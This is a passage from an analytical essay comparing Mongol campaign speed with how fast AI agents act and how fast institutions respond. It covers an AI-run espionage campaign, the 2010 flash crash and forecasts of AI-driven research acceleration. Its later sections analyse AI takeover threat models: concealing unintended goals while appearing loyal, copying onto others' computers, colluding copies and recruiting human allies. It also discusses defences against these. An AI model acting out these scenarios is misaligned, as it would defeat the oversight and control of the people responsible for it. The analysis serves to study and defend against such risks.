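John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt of the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, were more interested in what the Mongols knew than in how they moved. "Cyberwar Is Coming!" (1993) predicted that knowledge, rather than mass or mobility, would decide future wars. It compared the side that knew more to a chess player who sees the whole board while his opponent sees only his own pieces. Arquilla and Ronfeldt said the Mongols had inspired them more than the recent American victory over Iraq, with which many readers connected the idea. In their account, the Mongols were almost always outnumbered and won through "absolute dominance of battlefield information". Mongol "arrow riders" kept commanders hundreds of miles apart in daily contact, and the Great Khan, thousands of miles away, heard of events within days.

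The table lists one-way delays for checking the claims about messages. It covers a rider with fresh horses travelling 50 miles (80 km) a day and a courier relay as fast as Ghazan's in Iran, which covered 224 miles (360 km) a day. A relay that fast needed well-stocked stations the whole way, which none of these routes had at the time.

| Route | Miles (km) | Rider's days | Fast relay's days |
|---|---|---|---|
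| Otrar to Bukhara, 1220 | 290 (470) | 6 | 1.3 |
| Legnica to the Sajó, 1241 | 300 (480) | 6 | 1.3 |
| Mughan steppe to Balkh, 1221 | 1,050 (1,700) | 21 | 5 |
| Danube to Qaraqorum, 1242 | 4,100 (6,600) | 82 | 18 |

Commanders 300 miles apart could have been in "daily contact" in the sense that they could send a rider every day, but the news would have been about six days old when it arrived. The claim about the Great Khan is wrong for the western campaigns. News could be slow even over shorter distances. Khubilai, for example, learned of Möngke's death only after 39 days.

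"Absolute dominance" is also too strong. Slappy's *Command and Control Began with Subotai Bahadur, the Thirteenth Century Mongol General* credits Subutai's victories to a sophisticated system of command and control. At Mohi, however, Batu attacked without knowing that Subutai's bridge was unfinished, and a runaway captive had warned the Hungarians. The empire began to split in 1260, so it did not hold together for a century, although members of the ruling family governed its parts for much longer.

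The evidence better supports a more modest version of the argument, that the Mongols often knew more than their enemies before the fighting began. Chinggis had learned enough about the shah's quarrel with his mother to exploit it, and scouts rode well ahead of the main army. Much of this advantage came from months of preparation and from enemies who failed to send out their own scouts, and little of it came from courier speed.

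In the 1990s Arquilla and Ronfeldt extended the idea to small groups linked in networks. *The Advent of Netwar* (1996) dealt with the rise of networks as a form of organization, and *In Athena's Camp* (1997), a collection they edited, reprinted the 1993 essay. RAND wrote in its description of the collection that the era of massed field armies was passing, because quite small units could now call in precise missile fire almost anywhere. In a 2000 report on swarming, Arquilla and Ronfeldt described how many dispersed units converge on a target from several directions, strike, scatter and regroup for the next attack. They again used the Mongols as one of their examples.

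Mongol horse archers did fight rather like this on the battlefield, where they could see one another and follow signals. The resemblance is weaker for whole armies. A modern swarm depends on constant communication, but Mongol columns relied on a timetable and a known meeting place because they could not communicate for days at a time. They also usually came together to besiege a city and stayed until it fell.

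### Critics and defenders

Stephen Robinson's *The Blind Strategist* (2021) is the most thorough attack on Boyd's reading of history. Robinson argues that Boyd trusted Liddell Hart and a group of former German generals, who had exaggerated what manoeuvre achieved in the Second World War. The generals wanted to blame Hitler for their defeats, and Liddell Hart wanted credit for inspiring their victories. If Robinson is right, Boyd found the same pattern in so many wars partly because he relied on writers who already believed in it and had written it into their accounts.

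Fournier admires Boyd but supports part of this criticism. He says Boyd arrived at his theory first and "then went searching for proof", and that he relied on secondary works about the Mongols, such as Harold Lamb's popular biography of Chinggis. Fournier excuses this partly because he mistakenly thinks the primary sources came to light only after Boyd's death in 1997; J. A. Boyle's English translation of Juvaini had been available since 1958. Fournier also thinks Boyd missed that the Mongols aimed to annihilate opposing armies, which puts them closer to Clausewitz than Boyd would have liked.

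Boyd's account also leaves out attrition, which his slides mostly treat as the method of unimaginative generals. Yet the Mongols needed 23 years to defeat the Jin and over forty to defeat the Song. May's *Military Integration in Mongol Warfare* shows how much they came to depend on engineers, large bodies of infantry and eventually a navy. Those wars would have been a much harder test of Boyd's theory than Khwarazm.

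The theory is also difficult to refute. If the slower side wins, a supporter can say that the faster side's orientation was poor, or that the winner must have been inside the enemy's loop in some other way. To test the idea, a historian would have to measure how long each side took to respond before looking at who won. It would then count against the theory if losing commanders had usually responded promptly and sensibly until they ran out of men.

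Frans Osinga, a Dutch air force officer, had already answered some of these objections in *Science, Strategy and War* (2006), the fullest study of Boyd's thought. He argues that people who reduce the loop to speed have misread it, and that Boyd was mainly concerned with how organisations learn and adapt when they can't be sure what is happening. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Boyd simply told armies to hurry, but a weaker one to Robinson because, as Fournier points out, Osinga accepted Boyd's reading of history without checking Boyd's sources. Fournier himself defends Boyd by arguing that he used old battles only to illustrate his principles, in which case the Mongol examples help explain the theory but are not evidence for it.

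The simpler version still influences official plans. *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* describes how the loop underpins current American plans for linking forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and online. These plans aim to use better awareness of the situation to make the enemy keep restarting his own loop.

### Tempo in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides a more recent test. In September 2022 Ukrainian troops broke through a thin Russian line south-east of Kharkiv and reached Kupiansk, about 40 miles (65 km) away, in four or five days. The Russians had moved many of their better units south and did not expect a large attack near Kharkiv. They abandoned the town of Izium and a great deal of equipment, much as Boyd would have predicted. The Ukrainians advanced 8 to 10 miles (13–16 km) a day, slower than a Mongol army on a good march, but the Russians still could not respond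 in time.

The 2023 offensive was much slower. Ukraine attacked in the south in early June, against minefields and trenches that the Russians had spent months preparing. By the end of August it had advanced roughly six miles (10 km), to the village of Robotyne. The Russians had expected the attack, and clearing the mines took so long that they could bring up reserves.

In August 2024 Ukraine surprised the Russians again, in the Kursk region, and claimed control of about 390 square miles (1,000 km²) within a week. Russia then brought in more troops and had retaken nearly all of it by the following spring. Surprise let the Ukrainians break through, but they could not keep up the pace once they met an organised defence.

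Drones have since made surprise harder. By 2025 their operators could watch the ground for miles behind both front lines and often hit a vehicle within minutes of spotting it. Attackers mostly advanced in groups of a few men, so even a successful assault gained ground slowly. The two armies also competed to adapt, changing radio frequencies, software and tactics within weeks to get around each other's jamming. That contest fits Osinga's reading of Boyd better than the version that emphasises speed, but by the end of 2025 it had not enabled either side to repeat what happened at Kharkiv.

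## How fast AI systems act and how fast institutions respond

Most of the drones over Ukraine still had human pilots. AI agents, systems that carry out many-step tasks with little human direction, can work for hours without a person controlling them. They outpace the people supervising them by more on tasks that need only computing time than on tasks that have to wait for a laboratory, a court or a vote.

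### Where the speed comes from

A language model reads and writes much faster than a person, so each step takes less time. An agent that runs without stopping also works all 168 hours of the week, about four times as long as someone with a 40-hour week, so it would complete about four times as many steps even at a human pace.

Companies can also run many copies of a model at once. Training an engineer takes years, but a company can add another copy of a trained model whenever it has spare computing power. The copies can read one another's notes immediately, whereas Batu at Mohi did not know how far Subutai had got with his bridge. Because the copies have the same weaknesses, several may make the same mistake.

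Extra copies help only with work that can be divided:

total time = time for steps that must follow one another + time for all other work ÷ number of copies

Suppose a job takes one agent 100 days, and 20 of those days are spent on steps that must be done one after another. If ten copies of the agent split the rest of the work, the job takes 28 days. With a thousand copies it still takes just over 20, so adding copies can never make the job more than five times faster.

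### An espionage campaign run mostly by agents

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, noticed that hackers were using its coding agent to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group targeted about 30 companies and government agencies and got into a handful. The agents did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and, by Anthropic's estimate, stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

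In one typical job that Anthropic describes, the agents worked for 1 to 4 hours and the human operator for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, the agents worked for 2 to 6 hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes. The agents therefore worked roughly 18 to 30 minutes for each minute the operator worked. One operator could in theory run 18 to 30 jobs at once, provided that no two needed approval at the same moment. The attackers may have gained as much from needing so few people as from the speed of each intrusion.

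The most quoted speed needs to be read as carefully as Marco Polo's figures for couriers. Anthropic first announced that the agents had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". Even the corrected rate describes only the peak of the attack. The agents also made things up, reporting passwords that did not work and "secrets" that were already public, which slowed the operation because the operators had to check their results.

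Anthropic spent ten days mapping the extent of the campaign, using Claude to analyse the data. In that time, a single agent working without a break could have finished 60 to 240 jobs of one to four hours each. The attackers must have fallen short of that rate, because Anthropic banned their accounts as it found them. Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the company took to notice it.

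Models have since become better at this work. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured how well a model can exploit a flaw, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. A defender who had planned around the trend had about seven months less to prepare than expected.

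Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, used the newest models to do a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. But the organisations were also spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, software that experts and other AI tools had already examined closely.

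Finding software flaws faster does not by itself speed up repairs. Suppose a company normally receives reports of ten serious flaws a month, and its engineers can repair only that many. If reports rise by 262%, it receives about 36 a month, and the backlog grows by about 26 every month until the company hires more engineers or automates the repairs. Epoch AI expects that wide access to such models would force companies to patch their software much faster.

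### 15,000 pages of mathematics in 24 days

The fastest large AI project with good records is in mathematics. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, and about a hundred mathematicians proved it in some 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The agents wrote 43.1 million lines in 24 days, translating about 625 pages of the proof a day.

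People had earlier taken far longer to check much smaller parts of the classification. Fifteen people spent six years on one theorem, according to *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), an article about a team at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Tsinghua team used AI to check that theorem and three others between January and August 2026. Running independent tasks in parallel made its system 4.2 times as fast. When the article appeared on 3 September, a team member thought a check of the whole classification was still a very long way off, but Axiom released one 53 days later.

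Anthropic had a similar result in August, when Claude produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* shows that the run took about 11 days.

These projects suited the agents unusually well. Human mathematicians had already found the proofs, and Lean checked each step immediately, so the agents did not have to wait for a person to review it. The work still needed people. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* and reproduce the plan they gave the agents at the start.

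### The flash crash of 2010

Fast automated systems caused trouble well before language models. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 1,000 points, mostly within minutes. It had recovered to 348 points down by the close, according to *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

The American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traced the fall to an investor who wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The investor used a program that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The program finished in about 20 minutes, while the regulators said an earlier sale of the same size by the same investor had taken more than five hours.

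The rule created a feedback loop. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program sold 1,800 in the next. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these and quickly sold them to one another. That could raise the volume to 60,000 without adding any long-term buyers, and the program would then sell 5,400. The regulators concluded that heavy trading is not a reliable sign that a market has enough willing buyers. Misunderstood Finance (2010) reprints this conclusion.

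The E-Mini lost more than 5% in about four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's software paused trading in it for five seconds. Buyers came back and the price began to rise, although trading in some individual shares stayed chaotic until about three o'clock. No official could have understood the situation and ordered a halt so quickly. The exchange could act in time because people had decided beforehand what should trigger a pause and had set up software to carry it out.

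Explaining the crash took much longer. The CFTC and SEC published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) after 12 days. They had data on 19 billion traded shares and price quotes for every millisecond of the day, according to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010). The E-Mini had fallen for about five minutes, and the final findings came out 147 days later, on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

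The SEC approved new automatic pauses for individual shares on 10 June, before regulators had a full explanation of the crash. American prosecutors took until April 2015, almost five years after the crash, to charge Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to it by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. The final findings had not mentioned him, and economists still disagree about how much his orders mattered.

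### Reporting deadlines, laws and treaties

A single figure for institutional speed is as misleading as one for Mongol speed. As the flash crash shows, institutions can take very different lengths of time to detect a problem, decide what to do and enforce the decision.

Detection can be slow even with good access. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models as of 15 July had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. The review came out on 5 November, 113 days later. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, so the delay probably did no harm.

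New laws set deadlines for part of this process. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. An agent working nonstop on jobs that each take one to four hours could finish 18 to 72 of them in 72 hours, and 90 to 360 in 15 days.

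Those numbers overstate how slow the laws are, because the developer can shut out a user or switch off a model long before the report is due. But the time limit starts only when the developer learns of the incident, and neither deadline requires the state to act once the report arrives. The laws also define a critical incident narrowly, mostly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the espionage campaign of 2025 would probably not have counted.

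| Case | Stage | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange software pauses E-Mini trading | Decision and enforcement, both automatic | 5 seconds |
| RAISE Act deadline | Reporting, after detection | 72 hours |
| Anthropic maps the espionage campaign | Investigation, with accounts banned on the way | 10 days |
| SB 53 standard deadline | Reporting, after detection | 15 days |
| SEC approves new trading pauses | Decision | 35 days |
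| METR's review of the July 2026 models | Detection | 113 days |
| Final findings on the flash crash | Explanation | 147 days |
| RAISE Act, from the legislature's vote to taking effect | Decision | About 18 months |
| Charges against Sarao | Enforcement | Almost 5 years |
| UN talks before drafting rules on autonomous weapons | Decision | 13 years |

The UN figure mostly reflects disagreement among governments, rather than slow news or slow officials. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013, under a procedure that in practice lets a few objectors block agreement. They agreed to start developing rules only on 21 November 2026, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts now have two years to write a text, and governments have not settled whether it will be binding. Like the shah during the siege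 of Otrar, governments had plenty of warning, and faster reporting would not have ended their disagreement.

### The "flash war"

Scharre (2018), in *Army of None*, worried that something like the flash crash could happen between armies. In a "flash war", one side's autonomous weapons misread a movement and fire, the other side's weapons fire back, and the fighting spreads before either government understands what started it. No one has the power to halt two hostile armies the way an exchange can pause trading for everyone.

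In *When Speed Kills*, Horowitz (2019) worried that a government that expects to lose quickly if it hesitates might give its weapons more autonomy beforehand, or attack first in a crisis. Because it cannot inspect a rival's software as easily as it can count missiles, it may assume the worst.

Some defensive weapons have worked this way for decades because their crews have so little time to react. A supersonic missile that appears 20 miles (32 km) from a ship and flies at 1,900 mph (3,060 km/h) arrives in 38 seconds. Navies therefore use guns that can track and fire without an order for each shot, while a sailor watches and can switch them off.

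Having a person make the decision does not always prevent mistakes. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery misidentified a British Tornado aircraft as a missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they shot the plane down, killing both men aboard. Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down an American jet and killed its pilot.

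Formal rules leave considerable room for speed. The Pentagon's January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve every shot. +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that Israeli officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target in Gaza that an AI system had suggested. The Israeli military disputed this and said that analysts examined each target independently. If the report is right, officers in those cases formally made the decision but had too little time to question the system's suggestion.

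A flash war is harder to start than a flash crash. Trading programs were already connected and allowed to act when the crash began, whereas most weapons must be within range of an enemy and have permission to fire. Ships and troops need hours or days to move. The danger is greatest where armed forces already face each other at close range, and in computer networks, where distance hardly matters.

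### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI speeds up its own development, institutions will have less time to prepare for each new generation of models. The best outside evidence that AI is doing so comes from METR, which spent weeks at Anthropic. METR estimates that the company's models are improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

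The estimate is fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Outsiders also cannot check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the most informative evidence before publication.

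Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not accelerated significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). But in an interview the following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but the report is better evidence because it rests on measurements.

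OpenAI's results help explain how agents can do so much of the work without speeding up everything. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, double the rate in March. The rate varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

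Agents with a 46% success rate may save a team less than 46% of its time, because people have to check their work. Suppose a team has 100 tasks of three hours each, or 300 hours of work. The agents complete 46 and people do the other 54, which takes 162 hours. If someone also spends half an hour checking each of the agents' 100 attempts, the total is 212 hours, and the team works about 1.4 times as fast. If each check takes an hour, the team works about 1.15 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, since a failed attempt may still contain useful work.

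Other parts of research can slow the work too. Kwa, a researcher at METR, discusses the extreme case, in which coding is useless without a matching amount of other work. If that other work previously took half of everyone's time, even instant coding could only double the output. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) similarly predicts that overall progress will probably lag behind measures such as the amount of code written. Outside computing, experiments are a bottleneck. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

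Even a moderate acceleration would mean that more AI progress happens while evaluators complete each assessment. At 1.9 times the old rate, what used to be a year's progress takes about 27 weeks, and an assessment as long as METR's takes two-fifths of that time. At 1.4 times the old rate, the same progress takes 37 weeks, and the assessment takes less than a third of that time.

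## What the Mongol case implies for AI, and where the comparison fails

Slow assessments and laws would matter most if an AI system had goals its developers did not intend. Such a system could use the delay to gain control of computers, money or institutions before anyone stopped it. Writers who worry about this have looked for precedents in past conquests, though more often in the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru than in those of the Mongols.

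### Small forces that conquered empires

In an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo (2020) compared an AI takeover with three conquests of the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés took the Aztec Empire, Francisco Pizarro took the Inca Empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Cortés landed with about one soldier for every thousand in the Aztec capital, and two years later he ruled it. Kokotajlo was responding to people who thought an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. He concluded that a small force can sometimes win with moderately better technology and more skill at strategy and diplomacy.

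Kokotajlo called his cases suggestive and said they proved nothing about AI. Some readers objected that smallpox and other diseases accounted for much of the conquistadors' success in the Americas. He replied that disease had not helped Afonso. The choice of cases is a bigger problem, because three successes can't show how often such attempts succeed. When someone asked about failures after his talk that June, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas and starved, and said he did not know about the rest of the world (*Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*).

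James Miller directly compares AI with the Mongols in *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a January 2026 essay written with extensive help from AI. He credits Chinggis with an army whose "speed and flexibility shattered older states before they could coordinate a response". This fairly describes the conquest of north-eastern Rus in 1237–38, but not the decades-long wars against the Jin and the Song.

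Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collects reference classes for the same question. These are groups of past cases that give a forecaster a starting estimate. He points out that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented. A reference class can still be a reasonable starting point, but evidence about the AI systems themselves should soon count for more.

Neither Kokotajlo nor Miller sets out an argument from tempo step by step. Extended to the Mongols, their reasoning would go like this:

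1. An attacker that acts faster than its opponent can respond may beat an opponent with more soldiers or money.
2. Scattered forces can act together on a shared plan, even if they seldom communicate.
3. Governments and companies may not adapt before a fast attacker has won.
4. An AI system with unintended goals could therefore take control without far better technology than its opponents have.

These steps leave open whether anyone will build such an AI, and whether it would seek control. *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* addresses those questions with the premises that people could build an AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100, that competition would lead someone to build it, that some powerful AI would have the wrong goals, and that taking power would be useful for many such goals. The argument from tempo is about how a takeover would succeed, so someone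 could accept either argument and reject the other.

### Speed against a stronger defender

The Mongol record only partly supports the first step. Chinggis moved too fast for any relief to reach Bukhara, but the shah had months to relieve Otrar. Marching a third faster saved only a few days, and some of the armies the Mongols beat may have been smaller than theirs.

AI may think many times faster than people, so its lead could be much larger. But most plans involve waiting for deliveries, bank transfers or someone to open an email, and faster thinking does not shorten those waits. Suppose a plan to take over a company's systems needs 60 days of thinking and computer work at human speed, plus 15 days of waiting. The defenders need 25 days from the start of the attack to notice it and respond.

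| Speed of thinking and computer work | Working days | Waiting days | Total | First to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 60 | 15 | 75 | Defender |
| 5 times faster | 12 | 15 | 27 | Defender |
| 20 times faster | 3 | 15 | 18 | AI |
| No time at all | 0 | 15 | 15 | AI |

Defenders who could respond within 14 days would be in time however fast the AI worked. Most of the danger therefore comes from plans that involve little waiting, such as breaking into other computers, and from defenders who are slow to notice.

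An AI could also do much of its waiting while it still looked like a loyal employee. In the example, the AI working at 20 times human speed finishes on day 18. If nobody notices anything for the first ten days and the defenders then need 14 more, they are not ready until day 24. The Mongols could surprise a town, but they could not gather tens of thousands of horses on a frontier without looking hostile.

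### Acting together on a shared plan

The Mongol campaigns provide good evidence for the second step, since columns converged on both Maymun Diz and Baghdad. But those columns relied on advance planning and a fixed target, and Batu and Subutai failed to stay coordinated at Mohi even though they were fighting on a single battlefield.

Copies of an AI model would have fewer of these problems. Within seconds, they can exchange everything they have learned. Even without contact, two copies in the same situation may well work out the same plan because they start with the same training, whereas a khan could not count on his cousins to do so. In the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk, one participant estimated that large premodern empires seldom grew much beyond 60 million people. The Mongol Empire reached about 110 million and soon split in a war of succession.

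Being alike also has disadvantages for AI copies. A trick that fools one copy will probably fool the others. Developers can run a copy thousands of times in invented situations to see what it does, which the shah could not do with Chinggis. Such tests would be less useful if the model could tell them from real work. Copies that exchange messages on a company's computers also leave records, which the company can search if it has set up monitoring.

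We also don't know whether copies would want the same thing. If each copy cares only about finishing its own task, the copies have little reason to conspire. They would form one side only if their training gave them a shared goal in the wider world.

### Do institutions adapt in time?

Medieval rulers sometimes adapted, but it took them years. The Rus princes had 14 years between the Battle of the Kalka River and Batu's invasion and still fought separately. Hungary had 44 years between its two Mongol invasions, built many castles and did much better the second time. It had that chance because the Mongols left in 1242. An AI takeover might be permanent, in which case nobody could learn from it afterwards.

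MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. They expect a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions on matters such as new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracy and the moral status of digital beings. In their summary of the paper, they call a century's progress in a decade likely once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, even if computing power stops growing and AI does not speed up its own development. At that pace, ten times the usual one, technology would advance 15 years in the 18 months between the vote on New York's RAISE Act and the date it takes effect.

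In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, expect even less time. They write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic is 1.9 times as fast as before. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 below 4%.

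Everyone in the group now thinks that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have only the AI than only the world's best human researchers. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues' simpler calculations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, and one version of their main model gives February 2027. These results agree fairly well, but much of the evidence behind them comes from one company. With METR's figure of 1.4, which includes other companies' models, the same calculation gives only 1.3. Lifland and colleagues also say they have not worked out why their earlier model was wrong.

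Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to improve quickly and call it transformative. But they think people and organisations will determine how fast it changes society. For example, AI may find new drugs sooner while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and Narayanan took a similar view earlier in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which counts inventions as important as electricity and the internet as "normal".

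Kapoor and colleagues also question the evidence that AI is close to automating research. Most tests use tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI has improved much faster on these than on open-ended work. In their own first open-ended tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents had written. This is a reasonable objection to the forecasts for 2027, since METR's estimate is also about well-defined tasks. The objection applies less to hacking, because an agent can usually tell at once whether it has got in.

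Both groups accept that institutions are slow, but they disagree about whether slow institutions hold back AI's effects or only fail to control them. For lawful uses, Kapoor and colleagues have the stronger case, because a drug company has to wait for the regulator's approval. An AI that ignored the rules would not wait for approval, but it would still have to wait for deliveries and construction.

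### Winning allies

In his talk, Kokotajlo described military takeover as a diplomatic process of persuading people to obey, which has little to do with speed. The conqueror beats one rival at a time and uses each victory to gain allies for the next fight. Local allies made up about 98% of Cortés's army. People join partly because they expect others to join, so a claimant who looks like the obvious winner can end up winning.

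This fits the Mongols better than the argument from speed does. Their allies and recruits included the Ongut on the Jin frontier, Chinese engineers and sailors, and relatives of the Song general who surrendered Xiangyang. In 1259 more than three-quarters of Uriyangkhadai's men were local troops.

An AI would need people even more than the Mongols did, at least until robots could do most physical work. It could pay them, deceive them or make itself useful to them. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between people with AI advisers and people without, in which the side with advisers wins and the advisers end up in charge. If an AI could gain power this way, defenders would need to watch for growing dependence on it as well as sudden attacks.

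The Mongols came from outside, whereas AI systems already work inside the companies and governments they might threaten. The Mamluks are a closer precedent in this respect. The sultan of Egypt bought them as slaves and trained them to be his most loyal soldiers. Because they were already in the palace, they did not have to outmarch anyone when they killed his heir and took over the country in 1250, soon after his death.

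### Computing power as pasture

AI systems depend on chips, electricity and access to networks much as a Mongol army depended on grass. Large data centres cannot move, and their owners can usually disconnect them. An AI with unintended goals might therefore start by copying itself to other people's computers. Each copy would need enough suitable chips, and heavy use could alert the chips' owner.

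The comparison fails because an army had to move on once it had stripped the pasture, while an AI could stay on the same chips for years. Owners may also be reluctant to switch it off. Miller gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which the company tried to withdraw but brought back after protests from users who had become attached to it or built their work around it.

Defenders can use AI too, and they may have far more of it. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 100,000 copies of a model, and a group of copies secretly takes over 1% of that capacity. That leaves the company with 99,000 copies to the group's 1,000. Even if every copy works at the same speed, the company can put 99 times as much effort into searching for the group.

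That advantage depends on whether the 99,000 copies are trustworthy. If they are the same model as the intruders and have the same unintended goal, they may help them or fail to report them. The company would do better to use a different model as a guard, even a weaker one, and to have people check a sample of its work.

Human approval can also slow the defenders down. If both sides' agents need ten minutes to plan a move, but the defenders must then wait two hours for a manager's approval, the attacker can make 13 moves for each of theirs, even though the defenders' technology is just as good. King Béla had a similar problem, because he could call out his army quickly but his nobles were slow to come.

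### Losing control without an attack

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control without any sudden strike. They discuss Critch and Russell's earlier account of how competition could push institutions to hand over decisions to AI. Automated companies work faster, and they can make deals faster still if they deal mainly with each other.

Suppose one bank's staff take two days to approve a loan and a rival's AI takes two minutes. The first bank loses customers until it automates too, even if its managers think that people make better decisions. No AI has to plan this, and each step may look sensible. The process could go on until the automated industries no longer need people, and people can no longer protect themselves.

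The Mongol campaigns are little help in judging this scenario, because the Mongols announced themselves and demanded submission. Speed still matters here, but in competition between institutions rather than in a race between attacker and defender. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption is weak if an early disaster would lead governments to halt development, but less so if the losses come slowly and most people welcome each change.

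The slow and sudden scenarios can also overlap. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who expects a slow catastrophe in which AI gets better at whatever people can measure. Some systems might also start to expand their own influence and eventually cause a sudden breakdown. A society that had already handed over its banks and power stations to AI would find it much harder to respond.

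### Shortening the reaction time

Defenders can improve their chances by responding sooner or by making the attack take longer. An automatic halt lets them respond sooner because it removes most of the time needed to report and decide, as the five-second pause did in the flash crash of 2010. But someone has to choose the trigger in advance, so an automatic halt works best against problems that people have already imagined.

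Another option is to give someone authority in advance. Suppose a company needs one hour to notice that an agent is misbehaving, two to inform the directors, 24 for the directors to agree and one to shut the agent down. Its reaction time is 28 hours. If the engineer on duty can stop the agent alone and needs half an hour to decide, the reaction time falls to two and a half hours.

Ghazan's pre-sealed travel permits for frontier commanders worked similarly, and each permit covered only a few horses, which reduced the harm a commander could do. An engineer's authority could have similar limits, such as being allowed to pause a system for a day but not to delete it. Without limits, delegation can go badly wrong, as it did when Jebe and Subutai followed the Volga Bulgars into an ambush.

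Neither measure helps when the people in charge disagree, as they did in Khwarazm and Hungary. Watney's July 2026 essay *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* argues that almost every policy goal depends on wiser and more capable institutions. The history supports this, but improving institutions takes time. Watney also reports that researchers at AI companies see a realistic chance that AI will start improving itself within one or two years, and few governments have reformed themselves that fast.

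### Slowing the attacker

Hardened systems slow an attack, as castles did in Hungary after 1242. Examples are offline backups, separate networks for power stations, and controls that two people must operate by hand. These measures also protect against human hackers, so they are worth having even if the fear of AI takeover is mistaken. Kapoor and colleagues call this general kind of resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

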